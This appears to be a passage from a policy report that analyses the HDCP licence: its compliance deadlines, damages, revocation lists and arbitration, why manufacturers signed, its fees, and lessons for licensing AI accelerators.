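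In practice, then, the rules depend mostly on manufacturers checking themselves before a sale and on the threat of audits, damages and lawsuits afterwards.

### When a design goes out of date

A television can meet the robustness rules at launch but later fall short, for example because an expensive tool has become cheap. The manufacturer then has eighteen months from when it learns of the problem or receives notice of it to stop shipping the old design. It does not have to recall or repair sets it has already sold. Television ranges change often, so many manufacturers could meet the deadline by fixing the fault in the next model.

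The deadline runs only from actual notice or actual knowledge, so a company that never looks for attacks on its products can keep selling a weak design until someone tells it about an attack. Companies with dormant HDCP get longer. They may ship the same inactive product for two years after notice, and sometimes longer with DCP LLC's permission, but they must stop activating HDCP in it after eighteen months.

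Devices sold to defeat HDCP can also start this process under the addendum. If many consumers begin to use one, DCP LLC will consider whether existing designs have become too weak, and it expects manufacturers to do the same. A manufacturer does not fail the tools test merely because such a device exists.

### How the rules change

DCP LLC can change the rules on its own, as long as the changes preserve compatibility and do not materially raise costs. These limits do not apply when it corrects an error or clarifies a rule without materially changing it. Adopters normally get twelve or eighteen months to comply, but only ninety days for most changes to procedures, such as those for ordering keys or disputing a revocation.

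Televisions that have already left the manufacturer are exempt from new rules. A set shipped after the deadline can still contain the old software if an update makes it comply before anyone uses HDCP on it. Updates to older products are mostly exempt too, unless the update in effect creates a new product. An update can count as a new product only if the maker markets it under a new name or a new main version number, such as 2.0 rather than 1.9 after 1.0. It must also either protect a service that the old version could not, or perform HDCP's functions in a substantially different way.

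The limit on cost has no figure attached, which weakens what looks like the adopters' best protection. The contract provides arbitration only for disputes over revocation, so a manufacturer that thought a change too expensive would have to argue that in court against the company that supplies its keys, or leave on ninety days' notice.

DCP LLC can also introduce costly requirements by attaching them to a new version of HDCP. A hardware root of trust would probably have been hard to impose on every 1.x manufacturer as an ordinary rule change, and DCP LLC put it in the addendum for 2.x instead. A manufacturer could in theory decline to sign the addendum and keep making 1.x televisions under the old rules, but those televisions would be unable to play some films.

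## What happens to a licensee that breaks the rules?

DCP LLC can end a firm's licence, ask a court to stop its sales, and claim up to $8 million for a serious breach of the compliance or robustness rules. Film owners that have signed the companion agreement can also go to court. But DCP LLC generally cannot switch off televisions the firm has already sold. It can revoke a device whose keys have leaked or been copied, but the licence forbids it to revoke a whole model just because it breaks the rules.

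### Finding a breach

Digital Content Protection's licence gives DCP LLC narrow rights of inspection. It may audit a firm's books and records only to check that the firm paid the right fees and sold its components exclusively to permitted buyers. DCP LLC pays for the audit and must keep the results confidential. An auditor could discover that a chip maker had supplied an unlicensed factory, but has no right to study how a television stores its keys.

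DCP LLC can buy a product in a shop to examine it. The manufacturer must also cooperate reasonably if DCP LLC asks for a sample, and must provide the service manual for each model under a non-disclosure agreement. The manual could help DCP LLC find a forbidden service menu. However, the licence doesn't permit DCP LLC to decompile or disassemble the product's software, so it would struggle to judge how well the software protects secret information.

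Content participants who believe in good faith that a model breaks the robustness rules can ask its manufacturer to explain the design to an independent expert. The content participants pay for the review, and they get only one per model unless the manufacturer revises the design to fix the alleged fault. The manufacturer may reject an expert on reasonable grounds.

The licensee may also refuse the review, and the film owners cannot argue in court that the refusal suggests guilt. A firm with a sound design has some reason to accept, because a favourable report could end the dispute cheaply, but one that knows it broke the rules would presumably decline. The review therefore seems better suited to clearing up misunderstandings than to catching deliberate offenders.

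### Thirty days to fix it

If DCP LLC finds that a television has a hidden menu for recording films, it sends the manufacturer a written notice describing the breach. The manufacturer then has thirty days to fix it. If the manufacturer doesn't, DCP LLC can send a second notice, which ends the licence after another thirty days. Ending a licence over a fixable breach therefore takes at least about two months.

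A manufacturer gets eighteen months, rather than thirty days, when new attack tools make a once-adequate design too weak. A manufacturer accused of poor security would therefore want to show that its design met the standard at launch.

If a breach is impossible to fix, DCP LLC can end the licence as soon as the firm receives notice. The contract gives no examples, but publishing a set of device keys would presumably qualify, since nobody can make them secret again.

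If a firm has signed the 2.x addendum, DCP LLC can also end its licence immediately after a third material breach, even if the firm fixed the first two. The clause doesn't limit how far apart the three breaches can be. A large manufacturer that releases dozens of models a year could plausibly commit three over a couple of decades, although DCP LLC may choose not to act on the third.

An expelled firm must immediately stop using HDCP and its keys. A firm expelled for a breach does not get the ninety days that a firm leaving voluntarily has to sell its remaining stock. After an ordinary expulsion, the firm has thirty days to return or destroy its confidential material, including any unused keys. It remains bound by its promises not to sue over HDCP patents, even though its licence to Intel's patents has ended.

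One licence covers all the companies in a corporate group, so a breach by one can affect the others. A group's television business could lose the licence because its projector business breached it.

A licensee's keys keep working after it is expelled. Keys are cheap, so a firm could buy several years' supply in advance and continue using them after losing its licence. Players would still accept its televisions, and DCP LLC would have to go to court to stop the firm.

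DCP LLC can also end a manufacturer's agreement without giving a reason, on six months' notice, once the agreement is ten years old. It must refund the unused part of the annual fee and let the manufacturer sell off its stock. Manufacturers that joined in HDCP's first decade have probably passed the ten-year mark, so DCP LLC could remove them without proving a breach.

### Damages and injunctions

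The contract fixes the damages for a material breach in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages:

| Material breach of | Sum owed to DCP LLC |
|---|---|
| the confidentiality agreement | $1 million |
| the compliance or robustness rules | the firm's profits on the offending products, but at least $1 million and at most $8 million |
| any other term | the firm's profits on the affected products, up to $8 million |

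For damages only, the contract defines a "material" breach narrowly, as one that has caused or is likely to cause commercially significant harm to HDCP's users, or that threatens HDCP's security. A firm can therefore lose its licence over a breach that carries no damages under this table. Failing to pay the annual fee is probably one example.

These sums hurt small manufacturers most. A small firm that made $20 on each of 5,000 non-compliant televisions would earn $100,000 and owe $1 million. A large firm that made $10 on each of two million such sets would earn $20 million and owe $8 million, leaving it $12 million ahead. The licence treats a series of closely related events as one breach, so the large firm would be unlikely to owe the maximum more than once for selling the same faulty design in different countries.

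The $8 million cap would be a poor deterrent for AI accelerator vendors. A vendor making $20,000 profit per chip would earn that much from 400 chips. A licence for accelerators would need a much higher cap or non-financial sanctions.

The flat $1 million owed for a breach of confidentiality is also poorly matched to the harm. A firm that leaked one television's keys would owe as much as one that leaked the global constant, which every 2.x device shares.

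A court might refuse to enforce the minimum payment. Under New York law, which governs the licence, an agreed sum that amounts to a penalty is unenforceable. This is probably why the clause begins with the parties agreeing that certain losses would be "impossible to estimate". A small firm charged ten times its profits could still argue that the sum was out of proportion.

A firm that breaches the contract may owe more than $8 million, because it must also cover the losses and legal costs that DCP LLC and Intel incur as a result. The contract puts no limit on this obligation.

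An injunction, a court order to stop selling a product, is probably a greater threat to a large manufacturer than damages. By signing the licence, a firm accepts that money alone may not make up for a breach and that an injunction is an appropriate remedy, but a judge still has to decide whether to grant one. If a product contains dormant HDCP, the firm can avoid an injunction against it by blocking activation within thirty days of notice. The firm can lose this protection if it repeatedly releases faulty products and corrects them only when DCP LLC complains.

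Most televisions come from factories outside the United States, where an American injunction has no automatic force. The licence therefore requires each firm to waive its objections to the courts of New York, California and Oregon, and to the enforcement of their judgments abroad, as far as local law allows. A court in the manufacturer's country would still have to agree to enforce the order.

### How film owners can sue

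Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue over a breach. The main exception is a third-party beneficiary, an outsider to whom the contract deliberately gives rights. The HDCP licence names content participants as third-party beneficiaries, as long as they have kept their promise about patent suits. Each participant can sue over any product that can receive or send video the participant distributes, which for a major studio means practically every television.

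A film owner can ask a court to stop a firm from making or selling a product that materially breaches the specification, the compliance rules or the robustness rules. It can also ask for an order against leaking keys and other highly confidential information. It cannot claim damages under the licence, but it keeps any claims it has under copyright law or other statutes. The losing side pays the winner's reasonable legal costs, up to $1 million, which should discourage weak claims.

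The film owner must consult DCP LLC before suing a licensee, but DCP LLC cannot veto the case. DCP LLC must notify the other content participants, which then have thirty days to join. Those that stay out lose the right to sue that licensee over the same breach, and the judgment binds them too. A manufacturer should therefore not have to defend separate suits from several studios over the same television.

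The studios' right to sue independently matters because their interests differ from Intel's. Many computer makers with an HDCP licence also buy Intel's processors, so Intel might hesitate to let its subsidiary sue a large customer, while a studio has less reason to hold back. The licence also prevents either side from making Intel a party to the case.

In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009), a US federal court found that the studios before it were also third-party beneficiaries of the licence for the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVDs. Film companies have more formal power over CSS than over HDCP, because they also choose five of the twelve directors of the association that licenses CSS. Intel owns all of DCP LLC, which licenses HDCP, so the studios depend more on their rights under the HDCP licence.

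### How revocation works

The sanctions described so far act on companies. Revocation acts on devices, and Intel included it in the first version of HDCP.

DCP LLC publishes revoked identifiers in a list called a system renewability message. The list has a version number, which lets a player identify the newer of two lists, and a digital signature, which prevents anyone but DCP LLC from adding devices. Each identifier takes five bytes, so revoking a thousand devices would add only about 5 kilobytes to a disc that carries the list.

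Suppose someone extracts the keys from one television and copies them into 5,000 illegal recording boxes, so that every box has the same identifier as the television. Once DCP LLC confirms the copying, it adds the identifier to the list and sends the new version to the content participants, and a studio puts it on its next disc. When a customer plays the disc, the player reads the list, checks the signature and stores the identifiers. If the customer later connects one of the boxes, the player finds the box's identifier on the list and does not send the film to the box.

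The original television has the same identifier, so it also stops showing protected films from any player that has the new list. Its owner may have bought it honestly and know nothing about the copies.

DCP LLC has no direct connection to the players. Cablefax's *The High Def Security Crack* explained that film owners have to include the revocation list with new discs or broadcasts before it can lock out a device. Someone who watches only old discs on an offline player may never receive it. The patent document *Apparatuses, Systems, and Methods for Renewability with Digital Content Protection Systems* describes delivery of the list on discs and says that players continually check for newer lists.

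ATSC's *System Renewability Message Transport* (2007), a standard from the American digital television standards body, defines how broadcasters send revocation lists over the air for HDCP and similar systems.

Computers need software to pass the list to the video output. According to Microsoft's *OPM_SET_HDCP_SRM*, a Windows computer receives the list with the video, and a command then gives it to the output. If HDCP is already running, the output immediately checks the connected devices against the new list and stops showing video if any of them is on it.

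The display code in Linux, in a copy published by Android KVM, reads the list of revoked devices from a file. If the file is missing, the code runs as if DCP LLC had revoked none. A Linux computer without the file would then accept every revoked television, unless a film service added its own check.

The contract also limits revocation to displays and repeaters, because players are the devices that check the revocation list. If someone stole a player's HDCP keys, televisions would go on accepting them. Film owners would have to rely on another protection system, such as the one on the disc, to shut that player out.

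### What the player does next

HDCP's own rules do not specify what a viewer sees when a player detects a revoked television. Under the 2.2 specification, the player abandons the handshake, but the licence includes a warning to manufacturers that neither it nor the specification defines how a product should respond to a revoked identifier. That response depends on upstream licences, such as the one for the disc system.

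If a device has been revoked, the usual result is probably a black screen. Evain, in an article for the European Broadcasting Union, expected one whenever authentication failed, and authentication includes the revocation check. The player could lower the resolution instead, but Evain found that few products did this.

### Three grounds for revocation

DCP LLC can revoke an identifier if any of the following is true:

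- Someone has cloned its keys, so that the same set exists in more than one device.
- Its keys have become public, or someone has lost, stolen, intercepted or disclosed them in breach of an agreement.
- The US National Security Agency, a court or another competent government authority requires DCP LLC to revoke it.

DCP LLC can act on its own initiative or at the request of a content participant. Manufacturers can also ask it to revoke identifiers issued to them, for example after a theft from a factory. They must swear to the facts and cover DCP LLC's costs, including any legal claims that follow.

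The contract does not explain why it names the National Security Agency. The agency may be named because it helped review exports of encryption products when Intel was designing HDCP. The clause lets a government disable particular devices without showing that anything is wrong with their keys. A licence for AI accelerators could use a similar clause for smuggled chips, provided that something checked each chip against the list before letting it work.

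Breaking the compliance or robustness rules is not one of the three grounds for revocation, and the licence expressly bars DCP LLC from revoking identifiers because a model or product line fails to comply. If a manufacturer sold a million televisions with a hidden recording menu, DCP LLC could try to stop further sales and claim damages, but the televisions already sold would keep working. It could revoke the identifiers of particular sets only if one of the grounds applied to them, for example if the manufacturer had put the same keys in several televisions. It could also seek a court order, which is itself one of the grounds, but a judge might be reluctant to order a revocation that the contract otherwise rules out.

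The licence also bars DCP LLC from revoking manufacturers' devices merely because HDCP's general security has failed, for example after outsiders break it.

These limits probably made manufacturers more willing to sign the licence. A manufacturer whose customers' screens all went black would face returns, lawsuits and lasting damage to its brand, so it might have refused a contract that let Intel's subsidiary black out those screens over a disputed design fault.

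In 2007, the owners of AACS, the system that encrypts Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, punished a whole product. They revoked the old keys after attackers had extracted keys from disc-playing software. New discs carried instructions that disabled playback in older versions of the software until the user installed a patch. Fox News' *Cracked High-Def DVD Keys Revoked* (2015) reported that Corel, one of the software's makers, warned customers that they would lose high-definition playback unless they downloaded the free update.

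Corel's customers could download new keys. Many televisions keep their HDCP keys inside a chip, so their owners might need a new circuit board. This makes revocation a much harsher remedy for televisions than for software.

The AACS case also shows that revocation lists work slowly. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) argued that the value of revoking a leaked key depends on how soon it happens, and that AACS could not respond quickly enough. HDCP has the same delay in delivering its lists, and manufacturers can object before delivery starts.

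### Objections and arbitration

DCP LLC must normally give a licensee fifteen business days' notice, and state its grounds, before revoking an identifier it issued to that licensee. If the licensee agrees, DCP LLC can revoke the identifier at once. Otherwise, the licensee can send a sworn statement of facts that contradict the grounds.

DCP LLC then has fifteen days either to drop the revocation, if the film owners that asked for it agree, or to declare a dispute. The firm or DCP LLC can start arbitration within thirty days of that declaration. A film owner that requested the revocation can also start arbitration, but normally needs at least two other content participants to join it. Others with a right to take part have twenty business days to decide.

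A single arbitrator, based in Portland, Oregon, hears the case and aims to decide it within a month of the hearing. If every step took its full time, the process would last about four months.

The arbitrator decides only whether one of the three grounds applies, and the side that wants the revocation must prove that one does. The contract is inconsistent about how strong the proof must be. Under one clause, that side must show a likelihood of success, the test for a temporary injunction. Another clause requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the ground more likely than not applies. The two sides normally share the arbitration costs. If the winner's evidence is clear and convincing, the loser must pay the winner's costs up to $1 million, but the arbitrator can never make DCP LLC pay another party's legal fees.

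DCP LLC sends the first notice to the firm that received the keys from it. Suppose that firm is a chip maker that bought the keys and put them in its chips. A television maker that used the chips can join the arbitration once it learns of the proceeding, but the contract does not list it among the parties DCP LLC must notify. The television's owner has no right to a notice or a hearing.

If waiting would cause substantial and imminent harm, DCP LLC or a content participant can ask a court to allow the revocation before the arbitration finishes. If the court allows it, DCP LLC need not wait the full fifteen business days.

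### If the revocation was a mistake

A court may allow a quick revocation that the arbitrator later finds unjustified. If the manufacturer then asks for a remedy, DCP LLC can choose between cancelling the revocation and paying for each affected device. The payment is the device's market value or $25, whichever is lower.

The licence caps DCP LLC's liability at the annual fee it received from the manufacturer in the previous year, which is $15,000 at the current rate. Suppose DCP LLC wrongly revokes 1,000 displays worth $300 each and chooses to pay. At $25 each, it would owe $25,000, but the cap would reduce this to $15,000, or $15 per display. The payment reaches the cap at 600 displays, so revoking 100,000 by mistake would cost DCP LLC no more than revoking 600.

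DCP LLC can avoid even this payment by cancelling the revocation. It would send out a corrected list much as it did the first, so a display could stay blank until the connected player got it from a newer disc or broadcast.

A separate rule applies when the wrong identifier is revoked through recklessness or gross negligence. The manufacturer can claim its direct losses, but only up to the key fees it paid in the previous six months, so a manufacturer that bought no keys in that time would get nothing. The annual-fee cap still applies.

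A manufacturer can owe $8 million for breaking the rules, more than 500 times the most DCP LLC would pay for wrongly disabling the manufacturer's products.

### How often DCP LLC has revoked devices

There seems to be no public record of whether DCP LLC has revoked any HDCP identifiers, or how many. In its note on compliance, DCP LLC says it has had over 4,000 device listings removed from websites and has taken to court persistent sellers of unauthorised devices and of devices that defeat HDCP. The note does not mention any revocations or terminated licences.

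This silence is weak evidence that revocation has never happened. The licence makes arbitrations confidential, and a manufacturer that agreed to a revocation would have little reason to announce it. But the revocation lists go out with films and ordinary software can read them, so a large number of revocations would have been hard to hide. DCP LLC has probably used the power rarely, if at all.

The licensor would have had good reasons not to revoke identifiers. Revoking a cloned one can disable an innocent customer's television, and since the HDCP 1.x master key leaked in 2010, anyone with the right skills has been able to generate replacements. Getting a website to remove a listing is quicker and doesn't disable customers' televisions.

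## Why did manufacturers sign?

Manufacturers signed the HDCP licence because it was cheap and their products could not otherwise show many of the films and programmes that people bought new screens to watch. Film owners rarely had to deal with screen makers directly, because they required HDCP through other contracts, such as the licence for building a Blu-ray player.

These upstream licences form a chain. A company that makes disc players needs keys to decrypt the discs, so it signs the disc system's licence. That licence allows the player to send a film out digitally only through an approved output, usually HDCP. The player needs device keys to use HDCP, so the company also signs with DCP LLC. A television maker doesn't need the disc licence, because televisions don't decrypt discs, but it still needs HDCP keys for its televisions to receive the film.

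### The "HD ready" label, 2005

Television makers came under pressure to adopt HDCP before most of their customers had any protected high-definition video to watch. According to CineNow's *HD Ready Label for HDTV* (2005), the European electronics and computer industry association EICTA published its conditions for an "HD ready" label on displays on 19 January 2005, and these included a digital input with HDCP.

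The public announcement, reproduced in AIB's *EICTA announces conditions for "HD ready" label*, described the label as a way for shoppers to tell which screens would work with future broadcasts. It did not mention HDCP. Europe's national broadcasters and the satellite company SES Astra supported the label, and manufacturers certified their own sets.

Westerkamp, who managed high-definition television issues for EICTA, wrote in an October 2007 article that the label required HDCP so that buyers would always get a high-definition picture, even if a broadcaster or film owner turned protection on. Some of the technical press had accused the industry of using the label to make copy protection compulsory. Westerkamp replied that labelled sets also accepted unprotected signals. That was true, but the critics also had a point, because no manufacturer could use the label without building in HDCP.

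EICTA considered requiring HDCP in receivers too but decided against it, because some future receivers for free channels might have no secure way to get revocation lists or the signal that switches HDCP on and off.

By the time EICTA introduced a companion logo for receivers, 90 companies with more than 150 brands had licensed the "HD ready" label, CDRinfo reported. According to Westerkamp, European homes had only about 500,000 high-definition set-top boxes at the end of 2006, so many manufacturers must have been adding HDCP for video that their customers could not yet receive. A set without HDCP would have gone on sale without the label, regardless of what was being broadcast. In the United States, rules for cable-ready sets, described by Widescreen Review, gave manufacturers another reason to include HDCP from July 2005.

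### Graphics cards without keys, 2006

Makers of graphics cards had no such label to lose. In February 2006 the hardware site FiringSquad tried to list the cards that supported HDCP and found none on sale, although ATI and Nvidia, the two main designers of graphics chips, had been advertising HDCP support for years. Technology Liberation Front's *Video Security Blanket* (2006) quotes FiringSquad's explanation that chips as far back as ATI's Radeon 8500 and Nvidia's GeForce FX5700 could do their part of HDCP, but a working card also needed extra hardware and keys licensed from DCP LLC.

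Engadget's *ATI and NVIDIA's "HDCP support" video cards don't support HDCP?* (2006) blamed ATI more than Nvidia. Nvidia had published specifications for compatible cards, whereas ATI was putting its own chips on cards that lacked HDCP keys.

Rene Froeleke, ATI's European technical PR manager, said in CDRinfo's *ATI*, a report from the same month, that the chips were "HDCP ready" but the cards were not yet "HDCP capable". ATI could supply card makers with a memory chip that had a secure area for the keys. It could not use a software update to add keys to cards already sold, because key distribution was strictly controlled. Someone who had just bought an expensive card would need another one to watch protected discs at full quality.

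Froeleke also argued that nobody needed HDCP on a graphics card yet, because there was no protected video to play, and that customers would not usually pay extra for "a feature they don't need yet". Meanwhile, ATI was quietly removing the HDCP claims from its consumer product pages.

In May some buyers filed a class action accusing ATI of having made false claims since 2003, in breach of warranty and state consumer protection law (Engadget, *ATI sued for misleading HDCP claims*, 2006). Harris (2006), in *ATI sued over HDCP compatibility claims*, attributed the problem to a missing chip from the supplier Silicon Image. That fits with the other reports if the chip would have held the keys.

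Low demand seems a more likely reason than price for the cards' lack of HDCP. A card maker that left out the keys in 2005 lost almost nothing. Froeleke expected the extra hardware to cost very little, and most of the added expense to come from the keys and from distributing a low-volume product. Television makers had to get their keys from the same company, yet they were signing up in large numbers.

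That changed during 2006, when high-definition discs went on sale. *A Cost Analysis of Windows Vista Content Protection*, a hostile account written late that year by the computer scientist Peter Gutmann and copied on HTYP, says no graphics card on the market had really supported HDCP "until earlier this year". So cards with HDCP keys seem to have arrived around the same time as the discs that needed them.

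### The Blu-ray licence

AACS, the system that encrypts Blu-ray discs, has its own licence for the companies that make players. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) contains a list of permitted digital video outputs, last revised in 2012:

| Output | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| HDCP | the player must check that encryption is working, that HDCP has processed any revocation list supplied with the film, and that no connected device is on that list |
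| DTCP, a system for home networks and similar links | the player must pass on the film's copying limits |
| WMDRM-ND, a Microsoft system for networks | the player must set Microsoft's rules to match those of AACS |
| DVI without protection | only on computers made by the end of 2010, and only at reduced resolution |

The reduced picture on unprotected DVI could have at most 520,000 pixels, about a quarter of the 2.07 million in full high definition. Manufacturers could keep making existing models with this output for one more year, until the end of 2011.

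Devices that use DTCP or WMDRM-ND often need HDCP too, because a device that receives a film from another device in the home may then have to send the picture to a screen. Under the settings that AACS requires for WMDRM-ND, any uncompressed digital video output must use HDCP. DTLA's *Approvals for Persistent Storage and Digital Output Reprotection Technology*, which covers the newer DTCP2, lists HDCP first among its approved outputs. A television with DTCP built in could decode the film itself and avoid HDCP, but its maker would then need a DTCP licence. Intel was also one of the companies behind DTCP.

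The owner of each protection system on the list, including HDCP, had to sign an approval agreement with AACS LA, the body that licenses AACS.

In 2006 manufacturers could still avoid HDCP by using component video, a good alternative that carried a high-definition picture to a television over an analogue connection without keys. AACS LA removed this option in stages. Players made after 2010 could send only standard-definition analogue video, except for existing models, which had another year. After 2013, manufacturers could not make or sell players with any analogue video output for film discs. The licence also defines a marker that a film owner could put on a disc, within certain limits, to make players reduce the analogue picture to the same 520,000 pixels.

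Because of these dates, several years passed before new players stopped working with early high-definition televisions. A sudden ban would have angered the customers most likely to buy discs and given manufacturers a reason to resist.

The Blu-ray Disc Association, which licenses the disc format, made it difficult for a studio to win those customers by selling discs without protection. From 16 November 2006, new player models had to reject certain commercial discs that lacked the protection required by its licence. A player maker therefore had to sign at least three contracts, for the disc format, AACS and HDCP.

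Some manufacturers had helped to write these rules. Disney, Warner Bros., IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony and Toshiba founded AACS, the disc system that approved HDCP as an output. Sony owned a film studio and made players and televisions. Intel owned HDCP. For these manufacturers, signing was part of a plan they had agreed with the studios, and the pressure fell mainly on their competitors. The film owners' contract, AACS LA's *AACS Content Participant Agreement* (2021), refers to the same list of outputs and contains the procedure for removing one.

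### Windows Vista and pay television

A disc player usually comes from one company, but playing a disc on a computer involves a player program, an operating system, a graphics card and the card's driver, often from different firms. The AACS licence requires the program's maker to check that HDCP is working, and the program can get that information only from the graphics driver.

Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007, included a component called the Output Protection Manager, which let a player program turn on HDCP and check whether it was on. If a card or monitor did not support HDCP, the program could block the film or reduce its resolution. Vista could still run and show unprotected video without HDCP, but a card maker could no longer expect customers to overlook a product that failed the check.

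Gutmann objected that Vista's protection would disable component video outputs, and that people who had bought cards advertised as supporting HDCP might have to replace them. Critics often blamed Microsoft for such restrictions. As a founder of AACS, Microsoft was partly responsible, but it would have struggled to support AACS-protected discs without them.

Pay-television companies faced similar contracts. Westerkamp explained that a film owner's licence obliges the broadcaster or pay-television operator to switch on suitable protection, which the receiving and display equipment must support. One such clause, in Law Insider's collection *Digital Outputs*, bans digital output of decrypted video except through HDCP or DTCP.

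Operators sometimes went further than film owners required. Westerkamp found that some set-top boxes in Germany, Britain and France used HDCP only for particular programmes, such as recent films, while others left it on all the time. Anyone who connected an always-on box digitally to a television without HDCP would lose every channel, including free ones, and would probably blame the television.

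European viewers can also receive pay television without a box, by plugging a module into the television. The television maker then needs a licence for CI Plus, the system that protects programmes between the module and the set. This licence is still in use, and a version of the agreement for devices is dated 1 January 2025 (CI Plus, 2025). No HDMI cable runs between the module and the screen, so HDCP matters only if the television sends the programme on to another device. The manufacturer still has to sign a contract about protecting video, but with a different licensor.

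### 4K video, to 2026

Ultra-high-definition (4K) video gave film owners a chance to ask for more protection, because almost every customer would need a new television anyway. In 2013 MovieLabs, a research company owned by the major studios, published a specification for protecting 4K and other premium films that called for HDCP 2.2 or better. The following year the US Consumer Electronics Association revised its definition of an ultra-high-definition television to require at least one HDMI input with HDCP 2.2 or equivalent protection. As with "HD ready" nine years earlier, an industry body had made the film owners' demand part of the product's definition.

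Some of the first 4K televisions came out too early to have HDCP 2.2. Their owners had a problem much like that of ATI card buyers. The televisions could display a 4K picture, but newer players would not send them protected 4K video.

Manufacturers that had already signed the HDCP licence had little reason to refuse version 2.2. Digital Content Protection charges no extra licence fee for the 2.x addendum, although firms still have to buy 2.x keys. The stricter robustness rules were probably a bigger concern, but refusing them would have meant giving up the market for 4K sets.

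The 4K version of Blu-ray uses a new system, AACS2, and its players need HDCP 2.2 to send a protected film to a screen in 4K. According to AACS LA's *License AACS*, an authorised outside body must test each AACS2 product, and the manufacturer must go through a two-step consultation on the product's resistance to tampering. HDCP has never required such outside checks. Player makers accepted them, probably because there was no other way to play the discs.

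Streaming services such as Netflix also require HDCP 2.2 when a separate device sends 4K video to a television. The registry of HDCP versions that editors from Google and Netflix drafted in May 2026 gives each version a standard name, so that a streaming site can check through the browser whether the connection to the screen meets a particular version. If it doesn't, the viewer usually gets a lower-resolution picture rather than none.

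Streaming has also weakened the pressure somewhat, because a television with a built-in Netflix app decrypts the video itself, so no cable needs protecting. A manufacturer could in theory sell a 4K television that streamed films without HDCP, although the apps would have their own security requirements. But the set would not show protected films from a games console, streaming stick, cable box or disc player, and few manufacturers would accept that to save a few cents per set.

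### What signing cost

For a firm that makes HDCP 2.x displays, uses one set of keys in each and orders only the keys it needs for the year, the fees on the Digital Content Protection price list work out as follows:

| Displays made in a year | Annual fee | Keys | Total | Cost per display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 | $18.00 |
| 10,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 | $1.80 |
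| 100,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 | 22.5 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | 3 cents |

The firm that makes 1,000 displays would have 9,000 sets of keys left over from the smallest order. If it used them in later years, its cost would fall to $15 a display. A firm that made 40 million televisions would pay $615,000, or just over 1.5 cents each. Keys normally take up to thirty days to arrive, but a firm can pay another $5,000 per order to get them in seven business days.

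Makers of HDCP 2.x players and other source devices pay a yearly charge based on how many they produce. It is $500 for up to 100 devices, $10,000 for up to a million and $20,000 for more than that. Including the separate $15,000 annual fee, a company making a million players a year would pay $25,000, or 2.5 cents per player.

AACS costs a player maker more than HDCP. Under its licence's fee schedule, permanent keys cost 8 or 10 cents a device, depending on the type. The licence limits each order to 50,000 keys and adds a $500 charge per order, so a maker of a million players would place twenty orders and pay another cent per player. The total is 9 or 11 cents per player before any annual fee, roughly four times the cost of HDCP.

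HDMI's licensor also gives manufacturers a small discount for including HDCP. Symmetry Electronics' *What are the licensing costs associated with HDMI* puts the royalty at 5 cents for a product that carries the HDMI logo, or 4 cents if it also has HDCP. On a million televisions this would save $10,000, a third of what the maker pays DCP LLC.

If a television maker earns $20 on each set and sells a million sets, the $30,000 cost of HDCP equals the profit on 1,500 of them. Signing therefore pays if leaving HDCP out would lose the company more than 0.15% of its sales. A company whose televisions could not show films from a disc player or cable box would surely lose far more than that, and customers would return many of the sets it did sell.

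For a firm that makes 10,000 monitors at the same profit per monitor, the $18,000 equals the profit on 900 of them, or 9%. If most of its customers are offices or factories, it might reasonably leave HDCP out. Small specialist manufacturers therefore had the best reasons to refuse the licence, and film owners had little reason to care whether they did.

Besides paying fees, a manufacturer has to build secure hardware, give up some patent claims and risk damages of up to $8 million. If it buys chips with HDCP built in, it shares much of the engineering cost with the chip maker's other customers. The legal risk is harder to estimate, but a large company that intended to follow the rules could probably accept it.

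DCP LLC could probably have charged large manufacturers much more, because they had few alternatives. The low price gave them less reason to hold out together, or to develop a rival system and try to persuade the studios to accept it.

### Five tests

HDCP's history suggests five tests for whether a similar licence could work in another industry. Because the tests come from one successful case, they are more useful for identifying where a scheme is likely to fail than for proving that it will succeed.

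1. Buyers need what the scheme withholds. Makers of graphics cards left out the keys while there were no protected discs to play, and seem to have added them only when the discs arrived.
2. The scheme can withhold it technically. Film owners could do this because discs and pay channels are encrypted, and a player without the right keys cannot show them. A free channel broadcast without encryption gives a manufacturer no reason of its own to sign.
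3. Those who control it act together. If one major studio had sold its high-definition films for use on any screen, manufacturers could have offered cheaper televisions that played only those films. The shared disc licences made it hard for a studio to do this.
4. Compliance is cheap compared with the sales at stake. HDCP easily passes this test for a maker of a million televisions, but may fail it for a maker of a thousand industrial monitors.
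5. No good substitute lies outside the scheme. Component video was a good substitute at first, and AACS LA took until the end of 2013 to remove it from new players. Pirated copies still play on screens without HDCP, but a manufacturer can hardly advertise a television on that basis.

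## How much did HDCP depend on public law?

Public law did little to make manufacturers adopt HDCP, but it did much to protect it from outsiders. American copyright law bans the sale of devices that remove HDCP, and patent, trade secret and contract law all support the licence. HDCP also had one official mandate, from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and cable. For a few years from 2004, the FCC required it in most high-definition televisions that manufacturers advertised as "digital cable ready". In 2013 a court threw out the order behind that rule.

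Manufacturers adopted HDCP partly on their own and partly because of the law. Burk (2005), in *Legal and technical standards in digital rights management technology*, uses seat belts to show how a government can get a safety feature used. A state could fine drivers who don't buckle up, require every car to have a device that stops it from starting until they do, or make manufacturers liable for injuries in cars without the device and leave the design to them. Burk adds that manufacturers sometimes adopt such designs on their own, or for a mix of voluntary and legal reasons.

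### Section 1201

Congress passed section 1201 of the copyright code in October 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Intel wrote the first draft of HDCP eleven months later. The section contains three main bans:

- Nobody may circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting a film without permission.
- Nobody may make, import or sell tools for circumventing access controls.
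- Nobody may make, import or sell tools for circumventing measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying.

A device counts as a circumvention tool if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for that purpose. HDCP arguably controls both access and copying, because a screen without keys cannot show a protected film and a licensed screen is not allowed to record it.

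Anyone injured by a violation can sue, so DCP LLC can bring a case even though it owns no films. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each device. At the top rate, someone who sold 10,000 illegal devices would owe $25 million, about three times the maximum fixed damages for a licensee that breaks HDCP's rules. Wilful violation for profit is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

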